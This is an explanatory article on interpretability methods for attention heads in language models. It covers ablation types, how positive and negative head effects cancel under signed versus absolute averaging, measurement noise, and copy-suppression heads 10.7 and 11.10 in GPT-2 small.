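# Signed and absolute averages of attention head effects, and heads that hurt performance

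## What does it mean for an attention head to help or hurt?

An attention head is a processing unit inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Each of a transformer's stacked layers contains several heads, which run in parallel and carry information from earlier words to later ones. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test case, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads, and larger models have a thousand or more. To find out what one head contributes, researchers usually ablate it, which means they replace its output with something uninformative, run the model again and compare the scores.

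Ablating an attention head often lowers a model's score, or changes it little if the head is redundant, as one would expect given that training adjusts all the heads together to improve predictions. But ablation can also raise the score. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, searched three language models of about three billion parameters for sets of at most three heads whose removal improves a given task. They chose the heads on one set of questions and tested the choice on another. In the model SmolLM3, setting the chosen heads' outputs to zero raised accuracy on arithmetic from 70.40% to 83.50%, with no retraining. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing a small group of heads with extreme SHAP values (a measure of each part's share in a prediction) also improved accuracy at predicting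 tokens of program code, but accuracy collapsed once the number of zeroed heads reached the hundreds.

A head matters to a task if removing it changes the score a good deal in either direction, and it helps only if removing it lowers the score. Papers differ in which of these they look for. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for heads that help, comparing accuracy before and after zeroing a head to find those whose removal makes a task go badly. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define a component's contribution as the absolute size of its effect, though they grant that the sign may be of interest. Ranking heads by absolute size can place one that hurts the score next to one that the task depends on.

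### From a head to a prediction

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

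*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream, which lies between the input and the logits, as a running sum. Each token position has its own vector, a long list of numbers that starts as an encoding of the token. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final sum into logits.

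An attention head "reads" from the residual stream at some positions and "writes" to it at another. Its attention pattern sets how much it takes from each position, and a separate set of weights determines what it takes and in what form it adds this to the stream. Heads in the same layer do not depend on one another and their outputs are added together, so it makes sense to ask what the sum would be without one of them. A head's output can raise or lower a given token's logit, and nothing in the architecture favours either.

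### Ways to remove a head

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) object in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant offset, and removing it then disturbs them for reasons unrelated to the text. The researchers found zero ablation noisy in practice and used mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of texts. This keeps whatever the head adds on every text and removes only the part that varies from text to text.

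Counterfactual ablation replaces a head's output with the output the same head produces on a different input. Papers also call it resample ablation, noising or activation patching, though activation patching also covers the reverse operation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) generally recommends patching between prompts over zero and mean ablation, because the experimenter decides what differs between the two inputs. If the prompts are "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", the swap affects heads that deal with the landmark, but not heads that respond only to the text being in English or about a location.

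The sign of a head's measured effect can depend on the ablation method. Before the unembedding, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size (LayerNorm in many models). *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, where only this rescaling could respond to the ablation. Zero ablation shrank the stream, so the rescaling enlarged the contributions of all the other components. On some tokens, this raised the correct token's logit even though the head itself had been adding to it.

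### The head effect and its sign

Much of the evidence on heads that hurt comes from a single small task, indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Their main score was the logit difference, the logit of the right name ("Mary") minus the logit of the wrong one ("John"). Across 100,000 sentences, it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A logit difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, because the model also gave probability to other continuations.

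The logit difference ignores those other continuations. Anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as evidence that some name comes next, cancels in the subtraction. Heimersheim and Nanda also favour the measure because the residual stream is a sum, so each component adds its own amount to the logit difference, apart from the final rescaling.

With a score in hand, the head effect on one input is

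**head effect = score of the intact model − score with the head ablated.**

A positive effect means that the head helps on that input, and a negative effect means that it hurts. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 3.5 on one IOI sentence. Ablating head A lowers it to 2.5, so the effect of A is 3.5 − 2.5 = +1.0. Ablating head B raises it to 4.3, so the effect of B is 3.5 − 4.3 = −0.8. "Mary" is about 33 times as probable as "John" in the intact model, 12 times without A and 74 times without B.

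These figures are invented, but GPT-2 small has heads of both kinds. Wang and colleagues replaced individual heads' direct contributions to the logits with those from sentences containing three unrelated names. The average logit difference dropped sharply when they did this to heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero). It rose sharply for heads 10.7 and 11.10, which they named negative name mover heads.

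Many papers subtract in the opposite order, taking the score after ablation minus the score before. Nguyen and colleagues do this with accuracy, so the gain of +13.10 percentage points they report for SmolLM3 is an effect of −13.10 points for that set of heads. Rushing and Nanda use the same order, and so does *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which covers ablations of whole layers. These numbers all need a change of sign before they can be compared with head effects.

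The order of subtraction alone doesn't determine what the sign means, though. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, also subtracts "before" from "after", but he patches in the opposite direction, starting from a run on an altered prompt and inserting a component's output from the original one. A positive number therefore means that the original output favours the right answer, and the sign needs no conversion.

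### Direct effects, indirect effects and attribution scores

A head's direct effect is what its output contributes to the final logits while every later component keeps its usual output. *Successor Heads*, a 2023 paper on heads that increment numbers and days, measures this effect by replacing the head's output with the ablated version only at the end of the model.

A head's indirect effect is the change it causes by altering the inputs, and therefore the outputs, of later heads and MLPs. To isolate this effect, *Successor Heads* (2023) ablates the head throughout the run and restores its original output at the end.

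With ordinary ablation, the head effect is a total effect, which includes changes in later components and can be far from the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The head effect is +0.2 because later components make up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. On some tokens the compensation exceeds the head's original contribution, so ablating a head that directly supported the correct prediction improves it. McGrath and colleagues compared direct and total effects layer by layer in a seven-billion-parameter model and found that they disagreed in most layers.

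Ablating heads one at a time takes a fresh run of the model for every head and every input. Nanda's attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. The gradient of the score gives, for each number in a head's output, how fast the score would change if that number moved slightly. Multiplying it by the change in the output gives the attribution score:

**attribution score = (intact output − replacement output) · gradient of the score.**

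The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. If a head's output has just two numbers, (2, −1), its replacement is (0.5, 0) and the gradient is (0.6, 0.2), then the change is (1.5, −1). The attribution score is 1.5 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.2 = +0.7, an estimate that the head helps. Kramár and colleagues subtract in the reverse order, which flips the sign. Scoring all components on a pair of prompts takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that this reduces the computation about 30,000-fold when scoring every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

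The estimate assumes that the model's score responds linearly to the change. Nanda found that this works decently for small changes, such as those to a single head's output, and badly for large ones, such as those to a whole residual stream. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace the main error to the nonlinear response, or curvature, of the network downstream of the change. When the curvature term is about as large as the estimate, the true effect can differ from the estimate in size or even in sign.

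Averaging over many prompts does not necessarily remove this error. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt, and that many components' errors on one prompt share a sign. Such errors can make weakly helpful heads look harmful, or the reverse. These patterns also make the errors partly predictable. On a factual completion task, corrections learned from exact measurements on a few prompts cut the error in heads' average effects by 75% to 79%.

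### Three meanings of "hurts"

A head may hurt by lowering the score on a narrow task, such as the logit difference on IOI sentences or accuracy on arithmetic. The heads that Nguyen and colleagues removed from SmolLM3 together hurt in this way, as does head 10.7 of GPT-2 small on IOI. A narrow task tests only a small part of what a model does, so the result is weak evidence about a head's effect on other tasks.

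A head can also hurt by raising the loss on ordinary text, in which case removing it lowers the loss. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) reports that ablating head 10.7 raised the loss on OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data. Head 10.7 therefore helps on ordinary web text, even though it works against the right name on IOI sentences.

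There is evidence that large sets of heads can hurt in this sense. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) trained on-off switches for the 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL on part of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Zeroing the 729 heads that were switched off after training improved perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 10.08 to 9.16 on a separate part of the collection, while removing 729 random heads raised it to 146.82. The 729 switched-off heads therefore hurt as a group on this benchmark, but each head might not hurt individually, and the group might not hurt on other kinds of text because the switches were fitted to Wikipedia.

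Finally, a head may push against the correct token on one input, whatever it does on others. Rushing and Nanda plotted the effect of ablating individual heads in Pythia-410M, using 5,000 tokens for each head, and found that it varied widely from token to token. Head 10.7 shows how one operation can produce both signs. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour a repetition of "love"; the head lowers that logit, which helps the correct "war". In an IOI sentence, earlier layers favour "Mary", which has also appeared before but is the correct answer, so lowering its logit hurts. Whether such a head looks helpful, harmful or unimportant on average depends on the mix of inputs and on whether the average keeps the signs of the effects.

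## How do opposing effects cancel in an average?

A signed mean averages a head's effects with their signs, so inputs on which the head helps can offset inputs on which it hurts. A mean absolute effect averages only the sizes of the effects. This prevents helpful and harmful effects from cancelling, but the result no longer shows whether the head helps or hurts, and random measurement errors no longer cancel either.

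### Four averages of the same effects

Let e₁, e₂, …, eₙ be a head's effects on n inputs. The signed mean M and the mean absolute effect A are

**M = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n**

**A = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n.**

The mean help P is the sum of the positive effects divided by the total number of inputs. The mean harm N is the sum of the absolute values of the negative effects, divided by the same total. A head that helps by 2 on half the inputs and does nothing on the others therefore has a mean help of 1.

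On any single input, a head's effect equals its help minus its harm, and the size of the effect equals its help plus its harm, because at least one of the two is zero. Averaging over all inputs gives

**M = P − N and A = P + N.**

It follows that P = (A + M)/2 and N = (A − M)/2, so M and A determine P and N, and vice versa. P and N are never negative, so their difference cannot be larger than their sum, and |M| is at most A. |M| equals A only if the head never hurts or never helps.

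The ratio |M|/A measures how consistently the effects go in one direction. It is 1 if all the nonzero effects share a sign and 0 if help and harm balance exactly. A ratio of 0.9 means that 95% of the total size of the effects lies in one direction and 5% in the other. The ratio does not depend on the overall size of the effects, so a head that adds only 0.01 on every input still has a ratio of 1.

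The table below gives invented effects for four heads on ten prompts.

| Head | Effects on the ten prompts | M | A | P | N | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 on all ten | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | +2 on five, −2 on five | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 on all ten | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | +0.5 on five, −0.5 on five, all from noise | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

M is 0 for both head 2, which has the largest effects in the table, and head 4, which does nothing. A is 1 for both head 1, which always helps, and head 3, which always hurts. The pair P and N is different for each of the four heads, but you can't tell from head 4's values, 0.25 and 0.25, that its effects are noise.

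### Earlier versions of the problem

Sensitivity analysis, the study of how much each input of a computer model affects its output, ran into the same cancellation. Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, proposed changing one input at a time from randomly chosen starting points. Each change gives an elementary effect:

**elementary effect = (output after raising one input by Δ − output before) / Δ.**

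Morris summarised each input by the mean and standard deviation of its elementary effects. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007) pointed out in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* that if raising an input sometimes raises the output and sometimes lowers it, the effects cancel in the mean and an important input can look negligible. This is a serious fault in a method for deciding which inputs to ignore. A high standard deviation next to a low mean would reveal such an input, but using both measures can be inefficient when a model has many inputs and outputs.

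Campolongo and colleagues therefore ranked inputs by the mean of the absolute elementary effects. They used absolute values instead of squares because absolute values are more robust. They acknowledged that this loses the sign, and recommended also checking the ordinary mean, which needs no further model runs. They took a low mean with a high mean absolute effect to indicate mixed signs, and two high values to indicate a single sign. The second half of this rule is only approximate. For example, effects of +5 on nine inputs and −1 on the tenth give M = 4.4 and A = 4.6, which are both high, and N = 0.1 reflects the one negative effect.

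DeepLIFT, a method that divides a neural network's output among its input features, is an earlier example of keeping positive and negative effects separate. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes the method, which compares every neuron's activation with its value on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. The paper illustrates the problem of cancellation with a small network that outputs the smaller of two numbers, a and b. The network computes a − b, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and subtracts that from a. With a = 5 and b = 3, the output is 5 − 2 = 3.

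The simplest DeepLIFT rule for nonlinear neurons passes the net difference of 2 through the middle neuron and splits it into +5 for a and −3 for b. After the final subtraction, a gets 5 − 5 = 0 and b gets the whole output of 3, as if a did not matter. Another rule, RevealCancel, calculates how much the positive input of 5 adds to the neuron's output with and without the negative input of −3, then averages the two results. It does the same for the negative input. This splits the neuron's output of 2 into +3.5 and −1.5, so a and b each get 1.5 after the subtraction.

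This cancellation happens inside a neuron on a single input, while M cancels effects across inputs, but separating positive from negative effects has a similar drawback in both cases. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that RevealCancel can assign importance to noise. If a neuron responds only above a threshold, small positive and negative fluctuations below it have no effect together, yet each can get a nonzero score when considered without the other. In their experiments on DNA sequences, the scores were less noisy when they used RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer and the simpler rule in the convolutional layers.

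### The noise floor

Suppose that a head has no effect on any input, but each measurement carries a random error from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation s. Positive and negative errors tend to cancel in M, so its standard error is s/√n, which shrinks as the number of inputs grows. The sizes of the errors cannot cancel, because none of them is negative. A settles at

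**√(2/π) × s ≈ 0.80s**

however many inputs the experiment uses. P and N each settle at half of this, about 0.40s.

With s = 0.5 and 100 inputs, the standard error of M is 0.05, A is about 0.40, and P and N are about 0.20 each. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error of M falls to 0.005, but A stays at about 0.40. Adding inputs makes A converge to a value that has nothing to do with the head.

The distortion is worst for weak heads. If the true effect is +0.5 on every input and s is also 0.5, A is about 0.58 and N is about 0.04, even though the head never hurts performance. If the true effect is +1 with the same s, A is about 1.01, an error of under 1%. A ranking by A is therefore fairly reliable for the strongest heads but unreliable near the bottom, where it mixes weak heads with inactive ones that have noisy measurements.

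Noise also affects the ratio |M|/A. For a head with no effect, the typical size of M is about 0.80s/√n and A is about 0.80s, so the ratio is around 1/√n, or 0.10 with 100 inputs and 0.32 with ten. A ratio of 0.3 on ten inputs is therefore no evidence of a consistent direction. A ratio near zero can mean either that large effects cancel or that there are no effects.

How much noise matters depends on the experiment. With zero or mean ablation, repeating a measurement of the logits gives the same number, apart from rounding, so differences between prompts are real, including when a head helps on one and hurts on another. Random choices add noise. In counterfactual ablation, for example, the replacement output may come from a randomly drawn prompt, and a different draw would give a different effect.

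Sampling outputs can also produce opposing effects that cancel. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. We measure a head's effect by comparing the score of one sampled answer from the intact model with that of one from the ablated model. Even if the head does nothing, the measured effect is +1 a quarter of the time and −1 a quarter of the time. Over many such questions, the signed average M tends to 0 and the absolute average A tends to 0.5.

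Repeating each measurement helps if the repeats are averaged before taking the absolute value. With 25 independent measurements per input, the floor in the earlier example falls from 0.40 to 0.08, but this takes 25 times as much computation. Another method needs only two independent measurements per input. The sign of the first indicates whether the head helps or hurts on that input. The size of the second is the estimated effect, counted as negative if the two measurements have opposite signs. For a head with no effect, the result averages zero. The method understates weak effects because the first measurement sometimes has the wrong sign.

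Another option is to compare heads with controls measured in the same way, which have a similar noise floor. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) sets this standard for zero ablation. In an experiment on 144 heads, it selects the five with the largest effects on one part of the data and tests them on another part against two matched control distributions of 1,000 draws each. The effects of the five heads clearly exceeded both (p = 0.001 each), and the ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in the two parts of the data. The evidence that the heads mattered more for the target task than for arithmetic was much weaker (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a rerun), so a head whose effect clearly exceeds the noise may still not be specific to the task.

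Noise can also change which parts a search method selects. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models by removing the connections with the smallest measured effects. Repeated extractions under the same conditions kept different connections, but the resulting circuits performed the same computation. The researchers suggest keeping only the connections that most runs select.

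### The correct answer or a fixed label

The head effect as defined here is positive when a head pushes towards the correct answer. In a classifier, one can also measure the push towards a fixed label, whether or not it is correct. A head can look consistent on one measure and inconsistent on the other.

Suppose a classifier labels reviews as positive or negative, and one of its heads always adds 2 to the logit of "positive". Removing this contribution lowers the logit difference by 2 on a positive review and raises it by 2 on a negative one. If the set has equal numbers of both, these effects cancel in the signed average, so M = 0 and A = 2, as for head 2 in the earlier table, even though this head does the same thing on every review. A head that recognises sentiment could show the opposite pattern, as the next table illustrates.

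| What the head does | Review | Push towards "positive" | Push towards the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always adds 2 to "positive" | Positive | +2 | +2 |
| Always adds 2 to "positive" | Negative | +2 | −2 |
| Adds 2 to "positive" on positive reviews and subtracts 2 on negative ones | Positive | +2 | +2 |
| Adds 2 to "positive" on positive reviews and subtracts 2 on negative ones | Negative | −2 | +2 |

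A is 2 for both heads on both measures, because changing the measure changes only the signs of the effects. Computing M on both measures distinguishes the heads. For the head that always favours "positive", the signed mean towards the correct label also depends on the mix of reviews. If 70% are positive, M = 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = +0.8, and the head appears to help only because most reviews are positive.

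These numbers are for zero ablation. Under mean ablation, a head whose output is the same on every review always has an effect of 0, but a head whose preference varies from review to review can still have positive effects on some reviews and negative effects on others.

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) keep the label direction in a score for the attention heads of a prompt classifier. The classifier, a 12-layer DeBERTa model, separates prompt injections (attempts to manipulate a language model through its input) from benign prompts. For each head on each prompt, they calculate

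**influence = push towards "injection" × the head's share of its layer × the layer's share of the total.**

The push is the dot product of the head's output with the difference between the two labels' output weights. Only this factor can be negative, so it determines the sign of the influence, which is positive when the head favours "injection" and negative when it favours "benign". The shares reduce the score of heads that contribute little to the residual stream. The score is computed without ablation and estimates only a head's direct effect.

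Bouger and colleagues then average over four groups of prompts: detected injections, missed injections, benign prompts that the classifier accepted, and benign prompts that it wrongly flagged. All the prompts in a group have the same correct label, so pushing towards "injection" is either always right or always wrong within that group, and label cannot be confused with correctness. For the whole network, they also sum the positive and negative influences separately, as with P and N but across heads.

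Their results show why a single signed average per head would be misleading. Head 6 of layer 11 is among the strongest heads in both directions for three of the four groups. On correctly accepted benign prompts, its average is 0.06 towards "injection" and 0.04 towards "benign". If both averages cover all the prompts in the group, the signed average M is 0.02 and the absolute average A is 0.10. On wrongly flagged prompts, the head's average towards "injection" rises to 0.13, and the head is not among the top heads for "benign".

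Part of that rise may come from the grouping. Wrongly flagged prompts are, by definition, benign prompts on which the total push towards "injection" was too strong, so heads that push that way will tend to score high on them, even if they respond to the same features as on other prompts. Bouger and colleagues also ablated the six highest-scoring heads for detected injections. The classifier then missed 257 more injections and correctly accepted 50 more benign prompts, as one would expect if those heads favour one label. The result was less clear when they ablated the six highest-scoring heads for accepted benign prompts. The classifier accepted only 9 fewer of these prompts and missed 138 more injections. The score identifies heads that affect the classifier's decisions, but the group on which a head scores highest is a poor guide to which prompts will be misclassified without it.

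### Where the absolute value comes in the calculation

A published score often averages over several levels: the tokens in a text, the texts in a batch and the batches in a dataset. Opposing effects can cancel at every level averaged before the absolute value is taken. Suppose a head's effects on two tokens are +3 and −1 in one text, and −3 and +1 in another. Taking the absolute value for each token gives an average of 2. Averaging within each text first gives +1 and −1, whose absolute values average 1. Averaging everything first gives 0. *DifFRACT* (2026), on tracing circuits in diffusion models, notes that sums over positions can hide a feature's opposing contributions, though this did not seem to limit its own analyses.

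Batch size can change which of two heads ranks higher. Suppose one head's effect on each text is +2 or −2 at random, and another's is always +1. If the program averages effects within each batch and then takes the absolute value, the steady head scores 1 at every batch size. The variable head scores, on average, 2 with one text per batch, 1 with two, 0.75 with four and about 0.4 with sixteen. A score computed from batch gradients can therefore depend on a setting that researchers usually choose to fit the computer's memory.

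Kramár and colleagues use both orders in one paper. They define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, |M|, but estimate it with the average of the absolute attribution scores, which corresponds to A. They take absolute values before averaging the scores because positive and negative estimates on different prompt pairs might otherwise cancel and make a component look much less important than it is. For a head like head 2 in the first table, the true contribution would be 0, but the estimate would be 2 even if the attribution scores were perfectly accurate.

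The mismatch does limited damage in their procedure, which uses the estimates to decide which components to measure exactly, starting with the highest. An overestimate leads to some extra runs, whereas an underestimate could make them miss a component. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) also averages absolute scores over prompt pairs, but for connections between components. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) takes the absolute value for each example when scoring heads for pruning. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), on protein language models, instead averages scores over 500 pairs of inputs and counterfactuals, then ranks components by the absolute value of the average. A component that helps and hurts in equal measure can rank first if absolute values are taken before averaging, but last if they are taken afterward.

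Averaging absolute values across inputs does not help when effects cancel within a single input. Suppose a head has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, for a total of +0.10. If a gradient-based method overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is only +0.01. To address this, Kramár and colleagues use GradDrop, which repeats the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. When the blocked layer carries the indirect effect, that effect no longer cancels the direct effect.

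Effects can still cancel in a measure that uses an absolute value. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a small language model's weights into simple parts and add up each part's influence on later parts over a dataset. For cases where signed influences may cancel, they also compute a variant that replaces the later part's activation with its absolute value before taking the gradient. This reverses the sign of the influence wherever that activation is negative, so the variant measures whether the earlier part increases or decreases the activation's magnitude. Increases on some inputs would still cancel decreases on others, so the variant resembles the switch from a fixed label to the correct answer more than it resembles A.

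Some methods avoid choosing between signed and absolute averages by discarding whatever changes direction. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) describes a way to find features involved in a fact by rephrasing the same prompt several times. The method drops every feature that moves up on some phrasings and down on others, then combines the sizes of the remaining movements. A rule like this would drop head 2 despite its large effects. It makes sense when the inputs differ only in wording, since a feature that encodes the fact should respond the same way each time, but less sense when the inputs have different correct answers.

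There is also some evidence against treating consistency as a sign of importance. *Beyond Patching* (2026) tests several ways of ranking the heads of GPT-2 small on six tasks. One ranking, which uses only how well the gradients on different inputs agree in direction, did no better than random selection on four of the tasks over most of the range of circuit sizes, and sometimes did worse. Gradient agreement is a different quantity from |M|/A, so the result does not apply directly to that ratio, but it is a reason to use the ratio to describe a head's effects and to rank heads by other measures.

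Effects can cancel across heads as well as across inputs. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave Pythia models four pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and asked for the label of a fifth pair. Some heads supported the correct label and others opposed it. Wang calls these writers and cancellers, and identified them on one set of prompts before measuring the effect of zeroing each group on 500 others. In Pythia-410M, on rules such as "the sum is greater than 7", zeroing the eight writers lowered the average logit difference by 0.25, and zeroing the six cancellers raised it by 0.29. Zeroing all fourteen heads together barely changed it.

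A researcher who tested only the whole group would have concluded that it was irrelevant. But the near-perfect balance depends on the ablation method. When Wang used mean ablation instead, the fourteen heads together had an effect of +0.17. The opposition between the two groups was more robust, appearing with both kinds of ablation, in all three models and for both types of rule.

Ranking heads by absolute effect did not show which group a head belonged to. Wang listed the 20 heads with the largest absolute effects under mean ablation in each model. Across the three models, the lists for the first type of rule contained nine of the 14 cancellers and one of the 27 writers. The lists for divisibility rules contained 16 of the 27 writers and one of the 13 cancellers.

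## Why do some heads reliably push against the right answer?

The best understood heads of this kind are 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small. When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, both heads lower that token's score. This can help the model complete "All's fair in love and" with "war", because 10.7 lowers the score of "love". The same behavior hurts in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the repeated token "Mary" is the right answer.

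### The two heads on IOI

Wang and colleagues found the heads while tracing GPT-2 small's answer backwards from the logits. The replacement experiment described earlier, in which the logit difference rose for heads 10.7 and 11.10, used path patching. It changed each head's output only on the direct path to the logits at the last word. Later MLPs could respond to the change, but later attention heads could not.

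The three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend mainly to "Mary", with an average attention probability of 0.59, and raise its logit. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to "Mary", but lower its logit.

To test whether a head copies names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what it would output if it attended only to one name. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which that name is among the five tokens whose logits the head raises most. Each name mover scores above 95%, and an average head scores below 20%. For 10.7 and 11.10, the researchers reversed the sign of the head's output, so the score measures how often the name is among the five tokens whose logits the head lowers most. This negative copy score is 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. The calculation uses every name in the sentences, not just the right answer, so it indicates that the two heads lower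 the logit of almost any name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues conjectured that the heads help the model hedge. Suppose a model gives 99% to its first choice and the rest to one alternative. Its loss is 0.01 when the first choice is right and 4.6 when the alternative is right. At 95% confidence, the losses are 0.05 and 3.0. The lower confidence raises the loss by 0.04 when the model is right and lowers it by 1.6 when the model is wrong, so it reduces the average loss if the model is wrong more than about 2.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and IOI would be a poor test because GPT-2 small nearly always favours the right name.

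### Copy suppression step by step

McDougall and colleagues studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and concluded that it mainly performs one operation, copy suppression. In the prompt "All's fair in love and", it works as follows:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text, in this case "love".
2. At the position of "and", head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head adds a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love".

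McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in *All's Fair in Love and Love* that GPT-2 small completes "All's fair in love and" with a second "love" when head 10.7 is missing. When the head is present, it lowers the probability of "love", and the softmax shares the lost probability among all other tokens in proportion to what they already had. This is enough to put "war" first. Head 11.10 does the same to a lesser extent.

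The head can work from just a prediction and an earlier copy of the predicted token, without storing the proverb or any other fact about which word should come next. For example, in "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", it makes "Adobe" less likely as the next word, which makes the correct word, "passwords", more likely.

To see how common this is, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of tokens in OpenWebText on which the head reduced the loss most. These tokens account for half of its loss-reducing effect. They counted a case as copy suppression if a token from the text was among the model's ten strongest predictions just before the head, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten it lowered most. Of the sampled cases, 80% met all three conditions.

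### Evidence from the weights

A narrow set of text examples can mislead, so McDougall and colleagues also examined the head's weights across GPT-2's whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. They used the weights that determine how the head changes each token's score when it attends to a given token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was itself among the ten tokens whose scores the head would lower most. A random token would be among those ten about 0.02% of the time.

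Most of the exceptions are function words, such as "of", "the" and "that". On real text, in 78.24% of cases where the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it lowered most. The head often lowers a closely related token even more, such as "prison" after "prisons".

Another set of weights determines where the head attends. The head computes a query for each position and a key for each position it can attend to, and attention is high where the two match. McDougall and colleagues built a query from each token as if the model were predicting it, then compared that query with the keys of all tokens. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the best match was the token's own key.

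That figure could arise simply because the head matches similar vectors, since GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and to convert the residual stream into logits. The researchers tested this by building the queries from the current input token instead of the predicted one. The match was far weaker, which indicates that the head responds to predictions.

The test simplifies the head's real inputs. On actual text, the residual stream contains much more than one predicted token, and some of that other information also affects where the head attends. When McDougall and colleagues calculated the attention from the predictions of the relevant tokens alone, they reproduced only 25% of the head's effect on the model's output. They reached 61% after including related word forms and fitting a separate adjustment for every token in the vocabulary.

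### How much of the head's effect this explains

McDougall and colleagues then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect remained. They changed the head in two ways:

- **Attention:** they kept the head's contributions only from the 5% of tokens in the text that the model predicted most strongly at that point, and replaced the others with averages.
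- **Output:** from each contribution they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from.

In the "love and" example, the head may still use "love" to lower "love", and can do little else. The researchers compared the resulting predictions with those of the intact model, using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Their result is

**effect explained = 1 − (average change with only copy suppression left ÷ average change with the head's direct effect removed).**

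The two restrictions together preserved 76.9% of the head's effect. The output restriction alone preserved 81.1%, and the attention restriction alone preserved 95.2%. On the 1% of tokens where the head matters most, the two together preserved 88.1%.

For comparison, the same restrictions preserved more than half of the effect of many heads in the last three layers that are not negative heads. Head 10.7 scored highest, at 76.9%, but part of that score reflects how permissive the restrictions are.

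The result also depends on whether the average keeps the sign. When McDougall and colleagues replaced KL divergence with the change in loss, copy suppression explained 82% of the effect with signs kept and 45% with absolute values. The head restricted to copy suppression reproduces the original head's average benefit well because its errors on different tokens partly cancel, but it is much less accurate on individual tokens.

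### Why the sign depends on the task

A short calculation shows when lowering a predicted token pays off. Suppose that the model gives a repeated token probability q before the head acts, and that this token is right in a fraction p of such cases. If the head lowers the token's logit by d, the average change in loss is

**change in loss = p × d + ln(1 − q + q × e^(−d)).**

With q = 0.5 and d = 1, the loss falls by 0.38 when another token is right and rises by 0.62 when the repeated token is right. The head therefore lowers the average loss if the repeated token is right less than 38% of the time. For very small d, the average loss changes by about (p − q) × d, so slightly lowering the repeated token's logit helps if the model is overconfident about repetition (q above p) and hurts if it is underconfident.

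Suppose the repeated token is right 30% of the time, and the score is the negative of the loss. The head raises the mean score by 0.7 × 0.38 ≈ 0.27 when the token is wrong and lowers it by 0.3 × 0.62 ≈ 0.19 when the token is right. The signed mean is only +0.08, but the mean absolute effect is about 0.45. A useful head of this kind can look unimportant in a signed average because it improves many predictions and worsens many others.

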